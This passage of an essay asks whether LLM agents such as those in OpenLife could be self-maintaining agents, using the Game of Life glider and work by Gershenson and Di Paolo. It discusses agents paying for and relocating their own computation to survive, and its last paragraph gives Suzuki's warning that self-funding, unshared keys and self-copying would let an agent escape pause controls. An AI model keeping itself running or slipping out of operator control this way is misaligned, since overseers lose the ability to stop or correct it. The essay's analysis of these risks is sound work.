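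Gershenson gives reasons for the second view. When a digital organism dies, the only physical change is in the contents of a computer's memory, and a copy can easily restore it. Living things, by contrast, have to do physical work to stay alive. When an agent on Masumori and Ikegami's grid reaches an energy source, the number representing its energy increases, but the agent receives no electricity.

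The best examples of artificial systems that must keep themselves running may be much simpler than an LLM agent. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) studies precariousness in the Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its example is the glider, a pattern of five "on" squares that travels diagonally. A square that is on by itself switches off at the next step, so the squares in a glider depend on one another, and a collision can destroy the pattern. Masumori and Ikegami could make their agents immortal by removing one line of code, but the Game of Life has no rule about gliders, so a programmer could protect them only by interfering with the rules for individual squares.

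The glider's fragility thus comes from its own organisation, even though it exists only in software. But it is not an agent, because it does nothing to avoid a collision. More complete examples have been hard to produce. In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo wrote that simulation models of systems that create their own identity under precarious conditions were "elusive".

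OpenLife's agents pay for real computation with real money, and a program that moved itself to a new server before the old one failed would really have kept itself running. OpenLife is therefore not a simulation in the way the grid is. The better objection is that its agents have not managed to support themselves, and that most of what they are made of would last without any effort from them.

### What would be enough

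On the wider view, the agent could be a network of memories, habits and working relationships that used hardware and a language model supplied by engineers. The network would have to fade unless the agent's activity renewed it, even while the program was stopped. The agent would also have to detect the fading and respond to it. Researchers could test this by withdrawing their support, as happened in OpenLife when the agents had only their starting balance. An agent that then paid for its own computing and kept its network from fading would have a good claim to meet all three conditions.

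Self-repair alone would not be enough for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish agency from self-maintenance because a system can have closure without any explicit connection to its surroundings. A program that only restored its own damaged files might sustain itself, but it would not be regulating an interaction with anything else.

On the metabolic view, the system would also have to make and repair its own material parts, including its chips and power supply. Earning enough to hire a technician would not meet this requirement, because the technician would do the rebuilding. People depend on farmers and surgeons too, but their own bodies turn food into tissue and heal wounds.

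Meeting even the wider view's requirements would make a system harder to control. Suzuki's agent currently stops if its operator stops running it or lets its money run out. Suzuki warns that an agent that earned its own money, held a key nobody else could use and made copies of itself would escape these controls. Suzuki wants a mechanism that lets a group vote to pause the agent to be in place before anyone combines these abilities.
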